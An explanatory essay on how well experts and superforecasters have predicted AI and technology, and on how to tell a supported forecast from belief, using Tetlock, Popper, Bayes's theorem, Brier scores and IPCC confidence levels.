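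The roboticist Rodney Brooks found a way to shorten such disputes. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions about AI, self-driving cars and space travel, with dates up to 2050. Brooks (2019) left the original text unedited and added the first of what he intends to be 32 yearly reviews. He grades his own predictions, but anyone can check his grades against the original text.

### How far ahead can experts see?

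The best evidence on expert judgement comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who wrote his questions before the events and made sure each had a clear answer. From the 1980s he collected some 28,000 forecasts about politics and economics from 284 experts. In a 2005 book, he reported that the experts did little better than chance and worse than simple rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Those who explained everything with one grand theory did worst, which fits what Luu found with very different material.

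Muehlhauser points out that the accuracy of the expert forecasts Tetlock studied fell *towards* chance over longer periods, and by less than he had expected. People often cite Tetlock as having shown that expert forecasts are no better than chance after five years, but his 2005 results mostly compared forecasts of one or two years with forecasts of three to five, because few of the longer ones had come due. How far ahead experts can predict depends on the question. In results for forecasts of up to 25 years, which Tetlock and his colleagues published in 2023, specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would move.

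Tetlock later ran a forecasting tournament that identified the first superforecasters. Most of its questions ran for only one to six months. Superforecasters have earned their reputation on questions of that length, so it is weak evidence that their growth forecasts for the late 2040s are accurate.

### AI forecasts so far

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts about risks to humanity, and included shorter-term questions that it could check within a few years. The first results, published in 2025, showed that both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. On four tests of AI ability, superforecasters had on average given the actual results a probability of about 10 percent, and experts in the field about 25 percent. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025,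 and experts had given it 8.6 percent. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

The same people were too optimistic about some climate technologies, such as cheap hydrogen made with clean electricity, so they were not simply pessimists about technology. Accuracy on the short-term questions was not linked to any particular view of the long-term risks, which means we can't use the results to decide whose view of AI catastrophe to trust.

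One group of professional forecasters greatly underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics. In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid them to predict AI's best score on MATH, a set of competition problems for school students. They expected 12.7 percent by June 2022 and 52 percent by 2025. The best score in June 2022 was 50.3 percent.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, erred in the other direction by predicting faster progress than occurred. It describes how AI could automate AI research and far surpass people by the end of 2027. In February 2026 the group checked the scenario's predictions for 2025 and judged that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. If the whole scenario unfolded at that pace, the events it places at the end of 2027 would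 happen in the spring of 2029.

The scenario's next stage has held up better. In it, AI doubles the pace of the leading company's research on algorithms by late 2026. METR's estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 implies that AI had made the company's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. The two figures measure slightly different things and METR's is very uncertain, but an outcome this close would have surprised most readers in April 2025.

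| Forecast | Made in | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists will be outperformed by AI within five years, so stop training them (Geoffrey Hinton) | 2016 | Hospitals still train them, and AI mostly assists | Too fast |
| More than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 (Elon Musk) | 2019 | Tesla started with a handful in 2025 | Too fast |
| 12.7 percent on MATH by June 2022 (Steinhardt's forecasters) | 2021 | 50.3 percent | Too slow |
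| FrontierMath's problems will resist AI for several years at least (the mathematician Terence Tao) | 2024 | 97.6 percent on a harder set by September 2026 | Too slow |
| 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, by mid-2025 (*AI 2027*) | 2025 | About 75 percent | Too fast |

The FrontierMath score comes from the Chinese technology site QbitAI. The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel has also underestimated how quickly AI would manage long software tasks.

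These examples are not a random sample, because people remember striking mistakes. Still, forecasters have more often underestimated how quickly AI test scores would rise and overestimated how quickly machines would replace workers. A company can improve a test score by training a better model, but to replace a radiologist it also has to satisfy regulators and hospitals and automate the parts of the job that involve talking to patients and other doctors. The software forecast in *AI 2027* is an exception, so it is sensible to expect rapid gains in ability and slower adoption, but that expectation may still be wrong.

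### Why the direction is easier to predict than the shape

A forecaster in 1967 who expected computers to become cheaper needed one trend to continue. Predicting an ordinary working day in 2000 also meant predicting what people would do with cheap computers, which depended on telephone networks, office habits and much else. Each added detail makes a scenario feel more convincing but less likely to come true. If a scenario needs five independent developments and each has an 80 percent chance of arriving on time, the chance that all five do is 0.8^5, or about 33 percent.

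Technologies also affect one another. The futurist Patrick Dixon correctly predicted that telephone lines would become much cheaper, and concluded that homes would have many of them. Mobile phones and the internet made most of those lines unnecessary. Dixon missed this effect even though, as Luu notes, he had expected both technologies to spread faster than they did.

The effects of AI similarly depend on other technologies. If robots that can do manual work arrive ten years after AI that can do any job on a screen, many office workers may move into manual jobs in the meantime. If both arrive together, there will be few jobs to move to. A forecast of AI's abilities in 2040 could be correct in either case.

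Institutions also respond to new technology. Keynes could hardly have foreseen how occupational pensions and married women taking paid work would change how people used their time. Schools, courts and trade unions will adapt to AI in ways nobody has decided yet.

Some forecasts affect whether they come true. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase the gases out, and the worst of the predicted damage never came. As the forecaster John Vanston writes, the best forecasts often fail to come true because decision makers act on them. In contrast, the computer chip industry's published roadmap of expected improvements helped bring those improvements about, because companies raced to beat it. A widely read forecast of rapid AI progress could attract investment that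 speeds AI up, or regulation that slows it down.

Regulation became a much more serious possibility in the autumn of 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Dario Amodei proposed a law that would let the US government block risky training. It would also make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The Next Web reported that Sam Altman and his OpenAI colleague Greg Brockman suggested that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

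Even people who know what a rule says may misjudge its effect. If a company built four much stronger models in a row and waited 90 days after each, the waits would add up to almost a year. But when Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days. Smaller-scale research at Anthropic continued during the delay, and a pause by one company does not stop its competitors. A forecast for 2030 therefore has to include a guess about which rules governments will adopt and how many companies and countries will follow them.

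## What separates a supported prediction from a personal belief about the future?

A prediction is supported when other people can inspect the reasons for it and later check whether it came true. It is still somebody's belief. On the Bayesian view, every probability measures how strongly a particular person expects something. A meteorologist's forecast of a 70 percent chance of rain is a belief in the same sense as Elon Musk's expectation that money will become irrelevant, but the meteorologist has far more evidence.

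### How evidence moves a belief

Bayes's theorem gives the rule for changing a credence when new evidence arrives:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose one person gives a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that AI will double productivity growth by 2035, and another gives 2 percent, or 1 to 49. They then see something that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The first person's odds become 3 to 4, or 43 percent, and the second person's become 3 to 49, or 6 percent. After four such independent observations, they would be at 95 and 62 percent. With enough such evidence, two people who start far apart can end up close, provided they agree on what each observation means.

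Few observations yet exist that could test claims about the 2040s, so people's answers depend mostly on their prior beliefs. High confidence also requires strong evidence. In Horgan's interview *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the AI researcher compares Bayes's theorem to the second law of thermodynamics, which rules out getting work for nothing. Moving from even odds to 99 percent takes evidence 99 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

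### Popper's case against prophecy

The philosopher Karl Popper doubted that anyone could have good grounds for predicting where history is going. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1962), he points out that ordinary scientific predictions are conditional. If you heat a kettle enough, the water boils. Economists can likewise predict that a black market will develop if goods are scarce, the government controls prices and nobody punishes offenders effectively. To make an unconditional prediction, a scientist has to establish that the condition holds, as a doctor does by diagnosing scarlet fever before predicting a rash.

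Popper argued that long-term prediction works only for systems that are isolated, stationary and repetitive. Astronomers can predict eclipses far ahead because the solar system comes close to meeting these conditions, but human society keeps changing in unprecedented ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that trends are no substitute for laws, because a trend can stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change. Popper was mainly criticizing Marxism, but his objection applies just as well to Ray Kurzweil, who extends a trend in computer chips back to the Big Bang and forward to the singularity.

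Most economic models of AI pass this test because they calculate what would happen if machines did a certain share of tasks. Quoting the result without that condition is misleading.

Popper's second argument is about knowledge:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can scientifically predict what they will discover later. Anyone who could state the discovery now would already have made it.
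3. So nobody can predict the course of history, as far as it depends on new knowledge.

Popper's argument bears especially on forecasts about AI, because AI is new knowledge and its developers expect it to produce much more. *Historical Laws*, a 1959 review, considered it premature to announce the collapse of the theories Popper was attacking. His second step leaves a gap, because people can predict that someone will make a discovery without being able to make it themselves. In 2024, for example, anyone could have given a probability that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would exist by 2030, though nobody could write one down. Popper's first step also relies on a trend, since it assumes that knowledge will go on shaping history as it has so far.

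Popper conceded in a 1957 preface that economists can test theories by predicting what will happen under certain conditions. The blogger naimisha_forest quotes the preface in *Can we predict the future course of history?*

Forecasters can also estimate rates and ranges without knowing which inventions will produce them. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this with the costs of 53 technologies. They treated each year's change in cost as a steady average plus a random shock. The shocks add up over time, and the average is itself an estimate, so the forecast becomes less certain at a rate that anyone can calculate. If the shocks are independent, the typical error in the logarithm of the cost is

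K × √(τ + τ² ÷ m)

Here K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of years of data. If a technology's cost has fallen by about 10 percent a year for 30 years, with shocks of about 15 percent, its cost in ten years should be around 37 percent of today's, with an 80 percent chance that it lies between 18 and 74 percent. In twenty years it should be around 14 percent, with an 80 percent range of 4 to 41 percent. Farmer and Lafond also allow a shock in one year to carry over into the next, which would usually widen these ranges.

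This is a good answer to Popper for quantities with long records, but it helps less with AI's effect on incomes, which has no thirty-year record.

### What the two camps assume

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that the dispute over whether AI will transform society is mostly about history and philosophy and only partly about technology. They describe two camps, each with a strong and a weak version.

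| | Strong version | Weak version |
|---|---|---|
| Transformationalists | Transformation is inevitable (Kurzweil, Sam Altman) | Transformation is likely if present trends continue and superintelligence is feasible (the philosopher Nick Bostrom) |
| Sceptics | Nobody can usefully predict technology so far ahead (the philosopher Margaret Boden) | Prediction is possible, but the optimists are using the wrong curve (the forecaster Theodore Modis) |

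Everyone in the debate has to answer three questions, if only by assumption:

1. Can people build an intelligence that isn't biological, and could they tell if they had?
2. How far back should forecasters look for patterns, and how far ahead should they predict?
3. Will innovation speed up, stay steady or stagnate as new bottlenecks appear?

Fisher and Severini think that science can't prove any of the answers. Anyone certain of the transformation has to be certain about all three answers, which in their view takes "a sort of faith in technology". They give the example of the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1983 that the singularity was more certain than the technical processes that would bring it about.

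Giving a probability instead of a certainty avoids most of this criticism, but the forecaster still needs a basis for the number. In 2014 Bostrom relied on surveys of experts. About 68 percent of the respondents came from conferences that the surveys' creators had organised, so Fisher and Severini suspect that the surveys partly measured how popular the idea of the singularity already was among respondents.

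The sceptics have untested assumptions of their own. Modis believes that anything that grows under competition follows an S-curve, which rises quickly and then levels off at a ceiling. On the standard S-curve, a quantity y with ceiling L grows at the rate

r × (1 − y ÷ L)

When an S-curve is at 1 percent of its ceiling, its percentage growth rate is still 99 percent of what it was at the start, so early data can hardly distinguish it from growth that never stops. Kurzweil says that he and Modis disagree only about when growth will level off. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72 percent of the population. In the United States it has reached about 92 percent. Modis had called his figure notional, but the gap shows how inaccurate an estimate of the ceiling can be when it is made halfway up the curve.

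Evidence since 2025 has narrowed the first question most. AI has proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for over a century, and a computer can check that the proofs are correct. Philosophers haven't settled whether such a system understands anything, but a correct proof is just as useful either way. Daron Acemoglu's narrower doubt has held up better. Fisher and Severini quote him arguing that where nobody can clearly define a good outcome, AI has to copy people and so won't outperform them. Mathematics has very clear outcomes, so AI's success there is little evidence of how well it will do in management or design.

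Uncertainty about the third question has narrowed only for AI research. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, which suggests that innovation is outpacing the bottlenecks there for now. The economy as a whole shows no similar change. The second question is about method, and no experiment could settle it, but forecasters need patterns going back to the Big Bang less now that they can measure AI's progress directly.

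Better AI test scores won't persuade everybody, and that may be reasonable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes "economic skeptics" who may accept that very capable AI is coming but expect it to transform the economy only in the 2040s or later. They would need to see AI's effects on output and prices to change their minds.

### Is it faith?

The logician Selmer Bringsjord and two co-authors, whom Fisher and Severini cite, made a harsher version of the charge in 2012. They called believers in the singularity fideists, people who rest a belief on faith instead of argument. They applied a framework for judging belief in miracles and other events that are important, unseen and distant in time. They concluded that neither deduction nor observation supported belief in the singularity, but they did not claim that it would never happen.

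One of their arguments was that human minds might be able to do things that no ordinary computer can, so nobody could be certain that machines would ever match people. That is correct, but it only refutes claims of certainty. Vinge replied that pure deduction is of little use outside mathematics, and that people planning for future technology should consider several scenarios and watch for signs of which one is happening.

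Some of the signs have since appeared. Bringsjord and his co-authors proposed their own milestone, a machine that could write a program when given a simple function in mathematical notation, and AI systems now do this routinely. A belief that was mostly faith in 2012 can have good evidence in 2026, even if the people who hold it haven't changed their minds.

Other critics look at where the belief came from. Geraci's *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* traces the idea of transcendent machines to Jewish and Christian beliefs about the end of the world. Even if that history is right, an idea's origin doesn't determine whether it is true. Johannes Kepler, for example, found the laws of planetary motion while looking for God's geometric plan.

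The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the idea of AI rapidly improving itself far beyond human ability rests on growth assumptions with too little support. This criticism is more useful than an accusation of faith, which people can only deny, because they can test a growth assumption by measuring the growth.

### Six tests for a prediction

"AI will change everything" can't be wrong, because the speaker hasn't said what would count as everything or by when. Six questions help to sort claims like this from better ones:

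1. Does it define an outcome and a date? "American output per hour will grow by more than 3 percent a year on average from 2028 to 2032" does.
2. Does it state its conditions? A forecast might assume, for example, that governments don't halt AI training.
3. Does it give a probability? "Could" covers everything from 1 to 99 percent.
4. Can other people see the reasoning and change the parts they disagree with?
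5. Does it name an observation that would change the forecaster's mind? For the productivity forecast, that might be a survey in mid-2028 showing that people still used AI for less than 3 percent of work.
6. Does the forecaster have a scored record on similar questions?

The tests show how much a listener can learn from a claim when it is made, and from the result afterwards. They don't show whether the claim will come true, since both vague and careful claims can turn out right or wrong.

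The sixth test is harder to apply to forecasts stated as probabilities. Popper wanted scientists to make claims that an observation could refute. But if someone gives an event a 70 percent chance and it doesn't happen, the forecast isn't refuted, because it allowed a 30 percent chance of that. The only way to check such forecasts is to score many of them together.

### How to score a forecaster

The usual method is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. In its common form, each forecast scores

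(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The forecaster's score is the average. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and somebody who always answers 50 percent gets 0.25.

Suppose someone makes five forecasts, giving each event a 90 percent chance, and four of the events happen. The squared error is 0.01 for each event that happened and 0.81 for the one that didn't, for an average score of 0.17.

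| Stated probability | Score if four of five happen | Score if three of five happen |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80 percent | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 90 percent | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 100 percent | 0.20 | 0.40 |

When four of the five events happen, the person who said 80 percent does best. In general, a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating an event's true chance, and exaggerating it makes the expected score worse. The last column shows how much luck matters in a short record. If only three events had happened, all three confident forecasters would have done worse than the one who said 50 percent every time.

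The score also depends on how hard the questions are. Anyone can score well by predicting dry days in the Sahara, so scores are comparable only when forecasters answer the same questions. Even then, every group can score badly on the same question. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of the gold medal it went on to win at the Mathematical Olympiad, and the experts gave it 8.6 percent. Those forecasts scored 0.95 and 0.84, both close to the worst possible score.

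Nobody can score a forecast of broad transformation before its date arrives, and even then there will be only one result. In the meantime, forecasters can build a record only on questions that are settled sooner.

### Likelihood and confidence

A probability of 50 percent can rest on a lot of evidence or almost none. Someone might say it after seeing 500 heads in 1,000 tosses of a coin, or because they have no idea what will happen. New evidence should move the second estimate much more, as Laplace's rule shows. After one success in two trials, the rule gives 50 percent, and another success raises this to 60 percent. After 500 successes in 1,000 trials, it also gives 50 percent, but another success raises it only to 50.05 percent.

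Climate scientists have a way to report both things. Under the IPCC's *AR5 Uncertainty Guidance Note* (2010), written for the UN's climate panel, authors describe their certainty with two measures:

- Confidence describes how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. It has five levels, from very low to very high.
- Likelihood is a probability. "Likely" means at least 66 percent, and "very likely" at least 90 percent.

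The IPCC's *Technical Summary* lists theory, data, models and expert judgement as types of evidence. Canadian climate scientists use the same confidence levels as the IPCC, and changingclimate.ca's *Confidence levels and likelihood statements used in this report* describes the boundaries between them as "fuzzy". Choosing a level is therefore also a judgement, but readers can at least see which part of the claim to question.

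AI forecasts would be easier to compare if people gave both a probability and their confidence in it. A forecaster might give a 20 percent chance that American growth will exceed 5 percent a year in the late 2040s, with low confidence because the models disagree and nobody has seen such growth in a rich country. A reader would then know that the 20 percent could easily become 5 or 50 after a few years of new data.

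### Three statements about AI

These three statements range from very hopeful to doubtful. In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman wrote that technological progress follows an exponential curve and would lead to a future both "unimaginably great" and "unstoppable" (quoted by Fisher and Severini). Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, whose median forecast was 3.5 percent growth in the late 2040s if AI progresses rapidly. Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise American total factor productivity by 0.66 percent over ten years.

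| Test | Altman | Surveyed economists | Acemoglu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome and date | Neither | Yes, American growth in 2045–2049 | Yes, productivity after ten years |
| Conditions | None | Yes, rapid AI progress by 2030 | Partly, he leaves out large scientific advances |
| Probability | No, he implies certainty | Yes, an 80 percent interval of 1 to 7 percent | No, a single figure |
| Visible reasoning | Partly, he extends a trend | Partly, written explanations but no shared model | Yes, a short sum with published inputs |
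| What would change it | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated, but each input can be measured |
| Scored record | No | Not over twenty years | No |

Altman's statement fails nearly every test. It is a prophecy in Popper's sense, and no result before the end of the century could show that it was wrong. Yet in the same essay he predicted that within five years computer programs would read legal documents and give medical advice, and they now do both. One person can make both supported and unsupported predictions, so it makes more sense to assess each statement than the person who made it.

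The economists' forecast is the best formulated, but its reasoning is weak, because many of the economists seem to have started from past growth rates and stayed close to them.

Acemoglu's forecast is the easiest to prove wrong, which is a strength. AI may already have raised American output per hour by around 1 percent, about as much as he expected GDP to gain in a decade. That estimate is rough and part of the increase came before 2024, so it doesn't refute him yet. But his figure now looks too low, and anyone can trace the likely reason to one assumption, that using AI would be profitable for 23 percent of the tasks it affects.

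### Interested and sincere speakers

People often respond to a forecast by pointing to the forecaster's financial interests. The investor Marc Andreessen dismissed some of those who warn about AI as "self-interested opportunists", chief executives who would profit if regulation kept out new competitors. Andreessen invests in AI companies, so someone could make the same objection to his claims, but a financial interest doesn't make a claim false.

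Bayes's theorem gives a better way to allow for motives. Suppose the head of an AI company would announce a coming transformation with 95 percent probability if it were really coming and 90 percent probability if it weren't. A listener who gave the transformation a 50 percent chance before hearing the announcement should raise that to only about 51 percent. The announcement is very weak evidence for the claim, but it isn't evidence against it. The listener should ignore it and look at whatever data the company can show. Insiders sometimes know things that outsiders don't, so an independent evaluator with access to a company's results provides better evidence than another interview with its chief executive.

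A speaker who loses money by making a claim is probably sincere, but sincere people are often wrong. In 1844 thousands of Americans expected Christ to return on 22 October, and some had left their crops in the fields. Temperament also affects forecasts. Fisher and Severini report that Geoffrey Hinton has attributed his worry about AI partly to being "mildly depressed". That might explain why he finds one outcome easier to imagine than another, but it doesn't make his arguments any better or worse.

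### When to act on a weak belief

Most people insure their homes without believing that there will be a fire. Acting is worthwhile if

probability × benefit of having acted > cost of acting

Suppose a government could spend $1 billion on a system that quickly supports and retrains people who lose their jobs, and that this would prevent $50 billion of harm if AI put millions out of work within a few years. The expected benefit exceeds the cost if the chance of such job losses is above 2 percent, so officials don't need to decide whether the chance is 10 or 40 percent before funding the system.

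Multiplying a benefit by its probability is a poor guide to action when the benefit is enormous and the probability is tiny and made up. By that calculation, an eternity in heaven would justify almost any sacrifice, but so would an eternity promised by a rival religion. Likewise, a small chance that AI saves civilisation seems to justify building it as fast as possible, while a small chance that it destroys civilisation seems to justify stopping. Anyone who wants to act on such a chance needs some evidence that it is larger than the chance of making things worse.

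Fisher and Severini warn that believing advanced AI is inevitable could be self-fulfilling, because companies and states with this belief will race to be first, and the race may be what brings it about. A company that buys chips because it thinks its rivals can't be stopped gives those rivals the same reason to buy more.

Popper recommended pursuing one specific goal at a time, so that people could notice unintended effects and correct them. This is sensible when the evidence is weak, because a small reversible step also produces information, but it only works if there is time to make corrections. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* argues that if AI advances very quickly, governments may have little time to adjust as evidence comes in, so they should prepare in ways that work across several scenarios. For example, expanding unemployment insurance or testing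 new vaccines faster would be useful even if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology.

For an individual, the consequences of being wrong often matter more than how likely a prediction is. Someone who thinks AI may soon change office work can spend a few evenings learning to use it and lose little if nothing happens. A 40-year-old who stops saving for retirement because they expect money to become irrelevant soon can spend a little more if they are right, but could be poor for twenty years if they are wrong.
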